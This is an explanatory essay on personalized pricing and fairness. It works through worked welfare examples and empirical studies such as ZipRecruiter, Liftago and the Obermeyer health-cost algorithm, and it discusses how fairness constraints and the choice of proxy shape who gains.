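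A seller that sees the same customers repeatedly can use their past choices instead. Liftago, a ride-hailing platform in Prague, shows riders competing offers from taxi drivers, and riders must often choose between a lower price and a shorter wait. *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time* (Buchholz, Doval and colleagues, 2025) uses these choices to estimate how much each rider dislikes paying and how much each dislikes waiting. The top quarter of riders valued their time about 3.5 times as highly as the bottom quarter.

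As with surge fares, neither method shows whether someone will pay more because of wealth or because of need.

### The case for progressive pricing

*Progressive Pricing* (Coker and Izaret, 2020) makes the clearest ethical argument for using such estimates. Coker and Izaret both work at Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. They claim that price discrimination is better than a single price, whereas earlier defenders had mostly argued that it is permissible. Their claim holds only if the price rises with what each customer is willing to pay and the seller charges only part of that amount, such as 50%. They call this progressive pricing.

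Their example has two readers of a business newspaper. Alice is a businesswoman who earns $25,000 a month, and Bob is a student with $2,500. Coker and Izaret measure the well-being each gets from income as the natural logarithm of that income, so an extra dollar adds less the more a person already has. The newspaper adds 0.1 to Alice's well-being, because she needs it for work, and 0.05 to Bob's, because he only reads it to keep up with business news. Each reader's gain is

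benefit − [ln(income) − ln(income − price)].

A price of $20 a month reduces Alice's gain from the newspaper by 0.0008, to 0.0992. It reduces Bob's by ten times as much, 0.0080, to 0.0420. If the newspaper instead charges Alice $35 and Bob $5, it still collects $40, but Alice's gain falls to 0.0986 and Bob's rises to 0.0480.

Coker and Izaret score the two schemes with four social welfare functions, which are rules that rank outcomes by combining everyone's gains:

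- Utilitarianism adds up the gains.
- Strict egalitarianism looks only at the gap between people, and prefers a smaller one.
- Prioritarianism also adds up gains, but a gain counts for more if the person is worse off to begin with. In the example, the score is the total increase in the logarithm of each person's well-being.
- Leximin picks the scheme in which the worst-off person does best, and looks at the next worst-off only to break a tie.

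| Rule | What the score measures | $20 each | $35 and $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Sum of gains | 0.1412 | 0.1466 |
| Egalitarian | Gap between gains (smaller is better) | 0.0572 | 0.0506 |
| Prioritarian | Weighted sum of gains | 0.0151 | 0.0158 |
| Leximin | Smaller of the two gains | 0.0420 | 0.0480 |

Progressive pricing ranks best under all four rules, which is notable because the rules often disagree. For example, a strict egalitarian prefers well-being levels of 40 and 40 to levels of 40 and 90, although nobody is better off with the first. Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection to egalitarianism, and the other three rules avoid it.

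Progressive pricing wins because it moves $15 from Alice to Bob, and the money matters about ten times as much to him. This is the same idea as giving the cleaner a higher welfare weight than the lawyer, except that the weights come from the two incomes.

### Income and need in the same number

Willingness to pay depends on both what people can afford and how much they would benefit. In this model it equals income × (1 − e^(−benefit)), which is about $2,379 a month for Alice and $122 for Bob. Alice's figure is 19.5 times Bob's because her income is ten times his and her greater benefit nearly doubles the result. Both differences raise her price, which fits the argument.

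The person willing to pay more can also be the poorer one. Suppose a medicine would add 1 unit to the well-being of a patient who earns $2,500 a month, but only 0.05 units to that of someone who earns $25,000. The patient would pay up to $1,580 and the high earner up to $1,219, so a system that sets prices by willingness to pay would charge the patient more. If the patient pays $35 and the high earner $5, instead of $20 each, their combined gain in well-being falls by about 0.0055 units.

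Oddly, the egalitarian and leximin scores improve, because Coker and Izaret apply those two rules only to the gains from the purchase, and the patient gains more from the medicine than the high earner does. If the rules counted each person's overall well-being, both would favor charging both people $20, since the patient is still the worse off of the two. An egalitarian who cares about overall well-being therefore has less reason to welcome progressive pricing than the scores suggest.

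Mazrekaj, Verhagen and colleagues (2024) replied to the original argument in *Does Price Personalization Ethically Outperform Unitary Pricing?* by running simulations with the two incomes swapped. They still charged more to Alice, the reader who benefits more, although she was now the poorer one, and the utilitarian and prioritarian results reversed. But with the incomes swapped, Alice would pay at most $238 and Bob $1,219, so a system that tracked willingness to pay would charge Bob more. The simulations are therefore better evidence against pricing by benefit than against pricing by willingness to pay. The medicine example shows that pricing by willingness to pay can also go wrong if the poorer person's need is great enough.

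Coker and Izaret accept part of this. They think a higher price needs no special defence when a customer will pay more because of a higher income. When the reason is a greater benefit, they say someone must check for price gouging or exploitation. They cite John Locke's example of a ship that has lost its anchors and meets another with one to spare. Locke held that the captain with the spare anchor should charge what a ship in no distress would pay. Coker and Izaret treat such cases as outside limits on progressive pricing, not as objections to it. To respect those limits, though, a company has to know why a customer will pay more, and it often can't learn that from purchase data.

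### How much the seller takes

The result also depends on the newspaper charging far less than it could. Alice's $35 is 1.5% of the most she would pay, and Bob's $5 is about 4% of the most he would. If each paid their maximum, neither would gain anything from subscribing, so the utilitarian, prioritarian and leximin scores would all be zero. The gap between their gains would also be zero, so a strict egalitarian would rank this scheme best.

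Even the 50% rule leaves both readers worse off than a $20 price. Alice would pay $1,190 and Bob $61, and their combined gain would be 0.0766, roughly half of what they get when both pay $20. But a newspaper that wanted the most revenue from a single price would charge $2,379 and sell only to Alice. Compared with that, the 50% rule leaves both readers better off. Whether a personal price helps people depends heavily on what the company would otherwise have charged them.

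Charging customers different prices can sometimes benefit both the company and its customers as a group. The hotel whose guests would pay up to $180, $120 and $90 made a profit of $160 at its best single price and left them $60 of surplus. If it charged each guest 80% of their maximum, it would make $192 and the guests would keep $78. The sales rep would pay $24 more, but the student would get a room. If the hotel charged only 50%, its profit would fall to $75, and it would do better to return to a single price. It would earn the most by charging each guest their full maximum.

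Coker and Izaret give two reasons for a company to charge less than the most a customer will pay. The first is that the company can't be sure what that maximum is. If its software estimates the maximum at between $80 and $120, and the true figure is $90, a price of $100 loses the sale while a price of $80 gives up only $10. This reason weakens as the estimates improve. The second is that taking everything is "not the right thing to do". The good results for Alice and Bob therefore depend on restraint that isn't built into a profit-maximizing system.

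They also argue that some products couldn't exist without price discrimination. They imagine a software company that spends $100,000 to start up and $1 on each copy. It can sell 2,500 copies at $30, 5,000 at $10, 10,000 at $5 or 20,000 at $1. No single price covers the startup cost. After the cost of the copies, the best price, $30, brings in only $72,500. Charging each group of customers its own price brings in $115,000, which covers the startup cost and leaves a $15,000 profit.

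This is a good argument for price discrimination, but it is hard to reconcile with the 50% rule. If those prices are the most each group would pay, a company that charged half as much would make $52,500 and go out of business. To survive, it would have to take nearly all of the customers' surplus.

### The cost of being watched and charged more

Mazrekaj and colleagues also argue that the calculation leaves out how people feel about personal prices. They add one cost for both readers' dislike of having their data collected and another for Alice's resentment at paying more than Bob. They set each cost at 5% of the benefit the person gets from the newspaper, a figure based loosely on laboratory experiments about price discrimination.

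Alice's gain at $35 then falls to 0.0886 and Bob's at $5 to 0.0455. The total is 0.1341, below the 0.1412 they get when both pay $20, so the utilitarian result reverses. The prioritarian result reverses too, with a score of 0.0145 against 0.0151. Costs of 2.16% would be enough to cancel the utilitarian advantage. Leximin still favors the personal prices because Bob remains better off than at $20, and egalitarianism does because the gap narrows from 0.0572 to 0.0431. But part of that narrowing is levelling down again, since it comes from Alice's irritation and does nothing for Bob.

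These losses are large in the example. Alice would pay more than $2,000 a month for the newspaper, so losing 10% of the benefit is as bad for her as losing about $249 a month, though her price has gone up by only $15. Even at the 2.16% level, her two losses together are worth about $108. If Alice instead minded personal prices as much as losing another $15, and Bob as much as losing $5, the total would be 0.1440, and progressive pricing would still do better. The reply shows that the original result is fragile, but it doesn't establish that people's real dislike of personal prices is strong enough to reverse it.

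This dislike is well documented. Mazrekaj and colleagues cite a 2005 survey of 1,500 American adults in which 76% said it would bother them to learn that others pay less for the same products, and 72% objected to a store charging them less than other people because it was keener to keep them as customers. They also cite a field experiment with more than 50,000 customers, who bought less from a retailer after learning that it had sold the same product to others for less.

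Coker and Izaret acknowledge the problem and suggest that smaller price differences might sometimes be better. They also expect people to get used to personal prices, as they did with airline fares. Mazrekaj and colleagues agree that this could happen, but point out that the drawbacks may also become better known.

Customers resent personalized pricing only if they find out about it, as Mazrekaj and colleagues note. A company could therefore do better in a utilitarian calculation by keeping its pricing secret. Many people would see the secrecy as an extra wrong, but a sum of felt gains and losses leaves it out.

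### Who gains in practice

After the first ZipRecruiter experiment, Dubé and Misra calculated that the most profitable single price was $327. The most profitable personal prices ranged from $126 to $6,292, with a median of $277. Expected revenue per firm that reached the price page was $25.09 at the usual $99, $39.01 at $327 and $46.57 with personal prices.

The researchers tested the system on new firms in October and November 2015. ZipRecruiter charged 1,360 firms $99, and 23% subscribed, bringing in $22.57 per firm. It charged another 1,430 firms $249, and 15% subscribed, bringing in $37.79 per firm. It gave the remaining 2,485 firms personal prices capped at $499, and 15% subscribed, bringing in $41.59 per firm. The gain from switching from $249 to personal prices is less certain than the gain from raising the price from $99 to $249. The researchers estimated an 87% chance that personal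 prices were more profitable than charging every firm $249.

The effects on customers are estimates from their model. Compared with charging every firm $327, personalized pricing would give 63% of firms a lower price but reduce total customer surplus by 25%, because the firms willing to pay the most would lose a great deal. Firms charged less than $327 tended to be smaller, with about 10 employees rather than 20.

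Whether customers as a group do better depends on how their gains are combined. Dubé and Misra compare the ordinary average of the customer firms' surpluses with the geometric average, which gives more weight to firms that gain little, and the harmonic average, which gives those firms even more weight.

| Comparison | Ordinary average | Geometric average | Harmonic average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal prices without a cap, against $327 for all | −25% | +1% | +39% |
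| Personal prices capped at $499, against $327 for all | −2% | +17% | +49% |
| Personal prices capped at $499, against $249 for all | −11% | −1% | +15% |

ZipRecruiter's managers had said they were unlikely to charge more than $499, partly because they feared losing customers' goodwill. Capping personalized prices at $499 removed most of the loss in total customer surplus compared with a single price of $327, while revenue per firm stayed about 8% higher than at the single price.

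The choice of comparison matters even more. Every personal price in the model is above the $99 ZipRecruiter originally charged, so no firm gains compared with that price. Dubé and Misra instead use $327, the most profitable single price, as the baseline because they expect a maturing company to learn what its customers will pay and raise its price accordingly. That is a reasonable forecast, and ZipRecruiter did raise its standard price to $249 soon after the first experiment. A customer might still object to treating $327 as the normal price.

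Giving the software less information doesn't reliably protect customers. When Dubé and Misra removed some of the firms' answers from the pricing model, total customer surplus stayed below its level at a single price of $327, and in several cases it fell further than with the full data. When the groups are cruder, a firm that can't pay much may be charged the same price as firms that can pay more.

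The Prague study reached similar results in a different market, though Liftago didn't charge anyone a personal fare. Buchholz and colleagues used 1.9 million ride requests to model what would happen if it did. For the most common route between seven in the evening and midnight, they compared Liftago setting all fares and driver payments itself, without data about individual riders, with Liftago also personalizing the fares.

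The personal fares left 62.5% of riders better off, while total rider surplus fell by about 2.5%. Surplus nearly tripled for riders who cared most about both price and waiting, because the platform cut fares to attract them. Those who cared least lost about half of theirs. The average fare fell slightly, more requests ended in a ride, and profits rose by about 8% for the platform and 13% for drivers.

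Again, the result depends largely on the baseline. Under Liftago's real system, drivers bid for each trip and the platform takes 10%. Compared with that auction, personal fares reduced rider surplus by 35% and drivers' profits by almost three-quarters. Nearly all of the riders' loss came from Liftago setting prices itself, not from using personal data. If the platform used no personal data but charged everyone more for a faster pickup, it would make slightly more than under the uniform system, and riders would gain about 1.7%.

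In both studies, most customers gain but total customer surplus falls. That is roughly what a defender of progressive pricing would hope for if the customers who lose are rich, but neither study shows that they are. Buchholz and colleagues sort riders by how they respond to price and waiting time, not by income, and Dubé and Misra measure the surplus of firms. Both studies also measure gains in dollars, so they can't show whether the lower prices go to the people for whom a dollar matters most.

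### Whether personal prices treat people as equals

The philosophical dispute is partly about what equal treatment requires. In *Much Ado About Price Discrimination*, Marcoux (2006) argues that price discrimination treats buyers more equally than a single price does, on any reasonable view of equal treatment. If one person would pay up to $10 for something and another up to $5, a price of $5 gives the first a surplus of $5 and the second none. Someone might object that a single price at least applies the same rule to both buyers, but so does "charge everyone their maximum."

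Juan Elegido, in *The Ethics of Price Discrimination* (2011), defends the practice on different grounds. He thinks it is morally neutral in itself, and that a price is just if a substantial portion of customers in an open market pay it. A tired traveller who pays $300 for a hotel room on a rainy night has no grounds for complaint because another guest booked online for $80, as long as many guests pay $300, but a price of $500 set only for that traveller would be suspect.

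Elegido also rejects the idea that a fair price depends on the most the buyer would pay, because it would justify charging desperate people more. This objection applies to both Marcoux's equality argument and progressive pricing. Coker and Izaret answer that Elegido's test is too strict, because under a 50% rule perhaps no two customers would pay the same amount. That is true, but his test gives the traveller some protection. If the rain has raised the most the traveller would pay to $1,000, the 50% rule allows the $500 price unless someone notices the distress and steps in.

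In *Big Data and Personalized Pricing*, Steinberg (2019) begins by conceding much to defenders of the practice. Steinberg considers a future in which companies know the most each customer would pay and charge exactly that. If Bill would pay $20 for milk and Alex would pay only $4, Alex goes without at a single price of $5. With personalized prices, both get milk. Steinberg also accepts that wealth and well-being could end up more equally distributed.

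Steinberg objects that customers would lose their standing in the market, drawing on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's argument that equality is about how people relate to each other as well as what they have. Steinberg imagines Bill getting a message saying that the seller has calculated his limit for a set of DVDs at $40, and that Alex will pay $16. Unlike with a student discount, Bill can do nothing to qualify for Alex's price, and he can't shop around if every seller has the same data and quotes him the same $40. Steinberg concludes that such pricing defeats one of the main purposes of a market, which is to let people come away with more than they gave up.

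Coker and Izaret reply that Steinberg's main argument assumes companies take the whole surplus, when they might take half and leave customers the rest. The ZipRecruiter results partly support this, since customers in the model kept an average surplus of about $71 even with no cap on personal prices. But they kept it because the software couldn't identify the most each firm would pay, and better data might shrink it. The reply also does little to improve Bill's standing, since he might pay $20 instead of $40 and still have no way to check the estimate or bargain over it.

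The two sides also disagree about whether competition will end price discrimination. Marcoux expected the practice to be "ephemeral" even with online selling, and Steinberg interprets this as a prediction that rivals will undercut anyone who overcharges. Steinberg answers that price discrimination is possible only where sellers have market power, so there is little reason to expect competition to end it. Neither field study can settle this, because ZipRecruiter's managers expected no response from rivals and Liftago was by far the largest platform in Prague.

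Elegido compares a lower price for one customer to a gift, which other people have no grounds to complain about. Steinberg replies that a shop owner who takes $16 off Alex's bill is treating one customer better than another in the course of business, not giving a friend a private present.

Moriarty (2021), in *Why online personalized pricing is unfair*, also bases the objection on fairness, arguing that an online retailer that personalizes its prices competes unfairly. If the wrong lies in how the retailer competes, showing that Bob ends up with more money isn't enough to answer the objection.

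*The market as a public space* gives another reason to value prices that everyone can see. As the economist Friedrich Hayek described, knowledge about what things cost and who wants them is scattered among many people, and the paper argues that public prices help markets deal with this problem. They also give shoppers a reference point. Someone who sees a room advertised at $120 can compare it with the hotel next door and with what a friend paid last month, but a personal quote is much less useful for judging the next one. The scores for Alice and Bob don't count the loss of this information, because the example has only one newspaper and neither reader has to look for a better deal.

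## Fairness rules written into pricing software

A company can let software set different prices for different people while limiting how much the results may differ. The software then looks for the most profitable prices within that limit, which mathematicians call a constraint.

Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei (2022), in *Price Discrimination with Fairness Constraints*, study a seller that charges one price to everyone in group A and another to everyone in group B. The groups might be men and women, or new and long-standing customers. The seller maximizes

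profit from A + profit from B, subject to |M(A) − M(B)| ≤ (1 − α) × G.

M is the quantity the rule compares, such as price. G is the gap in M that would exist if the seller only maximized profit. The number α, from 0 to 1, sets the strength of the rule. At 0 nothing changes, at 0.5 the gap must halve, and at 1 it must disappear.

The formula doesn't supply M or α, so someone has to choose them. These are the main versions:

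- Equal prices: M is the price each group faces.
- Equal access: M is the share of each group that buys.
- Equal surplus: M is the group's average surplus, counting zero for people who don't buy.
- Protecting the worst-off: instead of comparing groups, the rule caps the highest price or sets a minimum for the lowest share. *Learning Fair Demand Models* calls this Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who put the least advantaged first.

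*Personalized Pricing in Social Networks with Individual and Group Fairness Considerations* (2025) limits the gap between two groups' average prices to an amount of money instead of using α. A regulator, for example, could set that amount.

### One product and two groups

Suppose willingness to pay is spread evenly from $0 to $100 in group A and from $0 to $60 in group B. The groups are the same size, and an extra sale costs the seller nothing. At a price of p dollars, the share of people who buy is (100 − p)/100 in group A and (60 − p)/60 in group B. In the table, surplus is the average per group member, and profit is the sum of the two groups' average profits per member.

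| Rule | Price for A, B | Share buying in A, B | Surplus in A, B | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50, $30 | 50%, 50% | $12.50, $7.50 | $40.00 |
| Equal prices | $37.50, $37.50 | 62.5%, 37.5% | $19.53, $4.22 | $37.50 |
| Equal surplus | $55.64, $25.64 | 44%, 57% | $9.84, $9.84 | $39.36 |
| No price above $40 | $40, $30 | 60%, 50% | $18.00, $7.50 | $39.00 |
| At least 60% of each group buys | $40, $24 | 60%, 60% | $18.00, $10.80 | $38.40 |

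Equal prices raise the two groups' combined surplus from $20 to $23.75, but B's surplus falls from $7.50 to about $4.22. If only customers' surplus matters, separate prices are better when a dollar to someone in B counts more than about 2.14 times as much as a dollar to someone in A. Many people would accept that weight if A were lawyers and B were students, but they would have less reason to if the two groups had similar incomes and B liked the product less.

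Equal prices and equal access can't both hold here. At any single price that brings in money, a larger share of group A buys than of group B. The separate prices already give equal access, since half of each group buys, so a company that switches to one price to be fair creates a gap in access. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters more for this product.

The rules for the worst-off also depend on what "worst-off" means. Group A faces the highest price but gets the most surplus, so a $40 cap helps only A. A minimum share of 60% helps both groups. Both rules do well in the table partly because the seller can accept less profit. A seller with high fixed costs might withdraw the product instead.

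### What the proofs establish

Besides price, access and surplus, Cohen and colleagues consider a fourth quantity, the average willingness to pay of the people who don't buy. They prove that a seller can't equalize all four across both groups unless the groups had the same average willingness to pay to begin with.

The proof adds up what buyers pay, the surplus they gain and what non-buyers would have paid, each averaged over the whole group. In group A, half the members buy at $50, which contributes $25. Their surplus adds $12.50. The other half would have paid $25 on average, which adds another $12.50. The total is $50, A's average willingness to pay. The same sum for B is $15 + $7.50 + $7.50 = $30. If all four quantities matched between the groups, these totals would match too.

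Even two of the four fairness rules usually can't be met together. When customers' willingness to pay is spread evenly from zero upward, as it is here, the only compatible pair is equal prices and equal average willingness to pay among non-buyers. When it follows an exponential distribution, another standard assumption, no two of the rules are compatible.

Cohen and colleagues also calculate how each rule changes the total gain, meaning profit plus customers' surplus. When willingness to pay is evenly spread, a little price equality always raises the total gain, but too much can lower it. Suppose group B would pay at most $20 instead of $60. Separate prices are then $50 for A and $10 for B, and the total gain is $45. If the rule closes 61% of the price gap, the prices become about $29.60 and $14.10, and the total gain rises to about $51, although B is worse off because it pays more. If the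 rule requires slightly more, the seller earns more by charging everyone $50, which no one in B will pay. The total gain then drops to $37.50, and A pays the same as it would without the rule.

In this model, equal access and equal surplus always lower the total gain when they change prices. Cohen and colleagues call the result of an equal-access rule "lose-lose" because both profit and customers' combined surplus fall, but one group of customers can still gain. If each sale to the original groups costs the seller $20, the separate prices are $60 for A and $40 for B, and 40% of A buys but only a third of B. An equal-access rule moves the prices to $62.50 and $37.50, and 37.5% of each group buys. Customers' combined surplus falls from $11.33 to $11.25, but B's rises from $3.33 to $4.22. Considering only customers, anyone who values a dollar to B at least as much as $1.10 to A would prefer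 the rule, and that is a modest weight for a clinic or a college.

### Equal averages and equal treatment

Personalized pricing software uses many facts about each customer, which creates another conflict. *Fairness, Welfare, and Equity in Personalized Pricing* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) distinguishes equal average prices for two groups from equal prices for customers who differ only in their group.

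Suppose a hotel charges business travellers $150 and tourists $100, whatever their sex. If 60% of the men and 40% of the women are travelling on business, men pay $130 on average and women $120, even though the hotel treats similar guests alike. To equalize the averages, the hotel must either charge men and women different prices for the same kind of trip or stop charging business travellers more.

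Kallus and Zhou show that a seller required to equalize average prices across groups earns less if it can't use group membership to set prices, since it has fewer ways to close the gap. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a seller that can't use group membership can't narrow a gap in access. About 42% of one group and 57% of the other buy, and any price change that keeps both groups in the market moves both shares by the same amount.

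According to Kallus and Zhou, the appropriate fairness rule depends on the market. They link equal average prices to ordinary consumer goods. For insurance and loans, they favor equal prices for customers who are alike in other respects, because riskier customers cost more to serve. Access matters in every market they consider, most obviously for goods such as vaccines, where personal discounts could help people who would otherwise go without.

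They avoid rules based on surplus because a seller sees only whether someone bought, not the most that person would have paid. They also doubt that willingness to pay is a good measure of benefit, since it also depends on income.

### Complying with an equal-price rule and keeping the money

A seller with very good data can satisfy an equal-price rule without giving up much profit. Strack and Yang (2025), in *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing*, suppose that the seller knows exactly what each customer would pay. Among customers who cost the same to serve, the rule requires two groups, such as men and women, to face the same distribution of prices. If 10% of the men see a price of $80, 10% of the women must see it too.

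The seller can comply by pairing each member of one group with a member of the other and offering both the same price. If a man would pay $90 and a woman $30, the seller makes $90 by charging $90 and only $60 by charging $30, so it offers both $90. The woman declines, but offering her that price keeps the two groups' price distributions equal. If another man would pay $60 and another woman $50, the seller makes more by charging both $50, and the man pays $10 less than he would have.

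Under the most profitable scheme, the customers willing to pay the most are charged that full amount, some of those in the middle pay a little less than they would be willing to, and those at the bottom get offers they can't afford. In one set of examples with equal groups and no costs, the seller captures at least 95% of the total possible gain, compared with less than 40% with the best single price. Either group may benefit more from the rule. Other things being equal, a larger group keeps less surplus because the seller has more reason to fit its prices to that group.

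A stricter rule would require equal outcomes, so that both groups buy equally often and pay the same distribution of prices. Strack and Yang prove that the rule helps the group with the higher willingness to pay and hurts the other. The seller pairs customers from the two groups by rank in willingness to pay and charges both the lower of the two amounts they would pay. With groups A and B from the table, the person in A who would pay $100 and the person in B who would pay $60 both pay $60. Everyone in B pays their maximum, while A's members pay $20 less than theirs on average.

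No seller knows its customers this well, but Strack and Yang find the same pattern in an example where the seller has only a noisy estimate of what people would pay. They don't show how large the effects would be in a real market. If the group willing to pay less is also poorer, a regulator that demands equal outcomes could harm the people it wants to help.

### Changing the estimate or changing the price

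A company can add a fairness rule either when its software estimates demand or when it picks a price. *Learning Fair Demand Models* compares the two.

When a company applies a fairness rule at the pricing step, the software uses its best estimate of demand to find the most profitable prices that satisfy the rule. When the company applies the rule at the estimation step instead, the software looks for the demand model that best fits past sales, but considers only models that would lead an ordinary profit-maximizing program to acceptable prices. In effect, the second method gives the pricing program a slightly distorted picture of customers so that it sets fairer prices. This is convenient if the program is a black box that the company can't alter. But anyone who inspected only the pricing step would find a system that maximizes profit and no sign of the fairness rule.

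The paper tests both approaches on a Swedish survey in which people said whether they would buy a vaccine against tick-borne encephalitis at randomly assigned prices. The researchers fitted a demand model to 1,151 responses and used it to simulate purchases. The table shows the results when a rule is designed to close 40% of the gap between people on low and high incomes.

| What the rule equalizes | Step | Change in profit | Change in customers' surplus |
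|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | Estimation | −0.7% | +11.4% |
| Average price | Pricing | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Access | Estimation | −10.9% | −42.6% |
| Access | Pricing | 0.0% | −0.1% |

Customers do better with the price rule at the estimation step and with the access rule at the pricing step. The paper proves a similar result for a small change in a simpler model, if the groups are similar in size and have faced similar past prices. The figures combine both income groups, so they don't show how much of the 11.4% goes to people on low incomes.

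A common approach in machine learning is to make predictions equally accurate for both groups, but the paper finds that this can fail badly in pricing. If one group's purchases are harder to predict, the software can equalize the errors only by making its estimate for the other group worse. It can treat that group as more sensitive to price than it is, which lowers the group's price, or as less sensitive, which raises it. Both errors satisfy the rule equally well, and standard optimization software may return either one.

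A fairness rule can also correct a mistake. If the software has overestimated what a group will pay, a price cap can move the price closer to the most profitable one, so the company and its customers both gain.

### Taxing companies that serve groups unequally

In *Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets*, Thibodeau, Nekoei and colleagues (2025) think it is unrealistic to expect profit-maximizing firms to adopt fairness rules voluntarily. They simulate a regulator that taxes a firm's profits according to how unequally it serves people on low, middle and high incomes. A learning program adjusts the tax rates, starting from a simple schedule in which fairer firms pay less.

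In a simulated health insurance market with two insurers, the tax raised the market's fairness score from 0.82 to 0.90, where 1 means that every income group is equally likely to be uninsured. The share of people without insurance fell from 13.7% to 12.1%, and after-tax profits rose slightly.

The results for consumer credit with five lenders were more mixed. The fairness score rose from 0.66 to 0.77, but the share of people without credit also rose, from 17.3% to 21.8%. Fewer people on low incomes lacked credit, but more people on middle and high incomes lacked it. Thibodeau and colleagues acknowledge that a market can score well on equal access by excluding everyone equally. When the simulated lenders colluded to keep prices high, 39.5% of people had no credit, yet the fairness score was 0.71, higher than under free competition.

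Thibodeau and colleagues report that the tax increased social welfare in the credit market by 15%. But they define welfare as average after-tax profit multiplied by the fairness score, so customers' surplus doesn't count directly. A regulator that cared about how many people could borrow might reject the tax.

### Whether companies use these rules

The clearest real-world examples of equal-price rules come from governments. Since January 2022, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has banned insurers from charging customers who renew home or motor insurance more than they would charge equivalent new customers. The FCA estimated that this would save consumers £4.2 billion over ten years. It also expected insurers to stop offering unsustainably cheap deals to new customers, much as group B's price rises in the example when A's falls. The FCA's *Premium hikes driven by claims costs* reports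 that an evaluation found the reforms were having the intended effect on the price gap between new and existing customers.

The European Union has a similar rule for men and women. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in insurance* (2025), a white paper from the consultancy Milliman, traces the rule to a 2004 directive, though some exceptions for insurance premiums lasted until December 2012.

There is much less evidence that companies add such rules by choice. Grari and Detyniecki (2024), in *OptiGrad*, describe a method for setting insurance prices that combines profit, sales and a fairness rule. Both work for the insurer AXA, so at least one large company has researched the idea, but that doesn't show AXA uses the method on customers. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Designing Fairness in Insurance Pricing* reports a trial on a French car insurance dataset, with gender as the protected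 trait, but this wasn't a live system either. *Learning Fair Demand Models* treats pricing without a fairness rule as normal practice among firms.

None of these works names a company that has voluntarily put a rule about equality between groups into the prices it charges. Some companies may have done so privately, since firms often keep their pricing formulas secret. The closest voluntary examples are plain price caps, such as ZipRecruiter's $499 limit. That cap resembles a rule for protecting the worst-off, but it protected the firms willing to pay the most.

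## Using one measure to stand for need, risk or ability to pay

A fairness rule can only compare people on something a company can measure, but the things that matter most, such as how much care a patient needs or how carefully someone drives, are often hard to measure. Companies therefore use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one they care about. For example, they use medical bills to stand for illness, or age to stand for income.

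Choosing a proxy involves a value judgment, because every proxy misjudges some people and someone has to decide which errors are acceptable. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a company that wants software to find good employees among its applicants. The company could define a good employee as one who is rarely late. But if people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, that definition counts against them even if they do the rest of the job better than their colleagues.

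### How a correct prediction can pick the wrong patient

Suppose a health system uses software to predict what each patient's care will cost next year, and offers extra help from a nurse to those predicted to cost more than $6,000. Two patients are equally sick. One lives near a clinic and sees specialists regularly, and this patient's care costs $8,000 a year. The other lives two bus rides away and can't easily take time off work, and this patient's care costs $5,000. The software predicts both costs exactly, so only the first patient gets the extra help.

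Better forecasting can't fix this, because both forecasts are already right. A cut-off just below $5,000 would admit the second patient but also many healthier people who live near a clinic, and the program might run out of places. Counting illnesses would work better. If both patients have four chronic conditions, a cut-off of four admits both.

The right measure depends on the program's purpose. Cost is a sensible target if the aim is to reduce spending, because the $8,000 patient may offer more room for savings, but it is a poor one if the aim is to help the sickest people. A health system that predicts cost and calls the result "need" has chosen between these aims, perhaps without realizing it.

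### The cost of care as a measure of illness

Many American hospitals used a commercial program that worked this way. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, with unusually good access to its inputs, predictions and objective. The magazine *Government Technology* identifies the program as Impact Pro, from UnitedHealth Group. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

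The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software used a year of each patient's insurance claims to predict their total medical costs for the next year. It didn't use race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost for a program with dedicated nurses and extra appointments, and asked doctors to consider patients above the 55th percentile for the same program.

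At the 97th percentile of the software's scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score. Yet the cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, so anyone who checked only whether those predictions were fair would have approved the software. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995.

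The gap arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study was insured, so lack of insurance can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to get to appointments, and that distrust and doctors' biases also reduce the care Black patients receive. They cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them a Black doctor.

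To measure the effect on the program, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients on either side of it were equally sick. Among the patients the software automatically identified, the share who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new models in the same way, each with a different target. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

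| What the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubles the Black share of the patients selected. Those patients account for about a quarter less of the spending and about 40% more of the illness. A hospital under financial pressure could reasonably hesitate to make that trade, but the choice depends on what the program should achieve, which can't be determined from statistics.

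The manufacturer chose cost, and Obermeyer and colleagues call that choice reasonable. Insurers already have the data, the program was partly meant to save money, and the rest of the industry did the same. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used tools, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

### What changed after 2019

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers and the company planned to include similar improvements in a future version. The 84% reduction was measured in the company's data and doesn't show that more Black patients later got help.

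On October 25, 2019, New York's financial services superintendent and health commissioner told UnitedHealth Group to show that the program wasn't discriminatory or stop using it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, the company had welcomed the study's "validation that the cost model was highly predictive of cost". The model did predict cost well, but according to the study, cost was the wrong thing to predict. The company also said that hospitals should use the score alongside other information, especially the doctor's knowledge of the patient.

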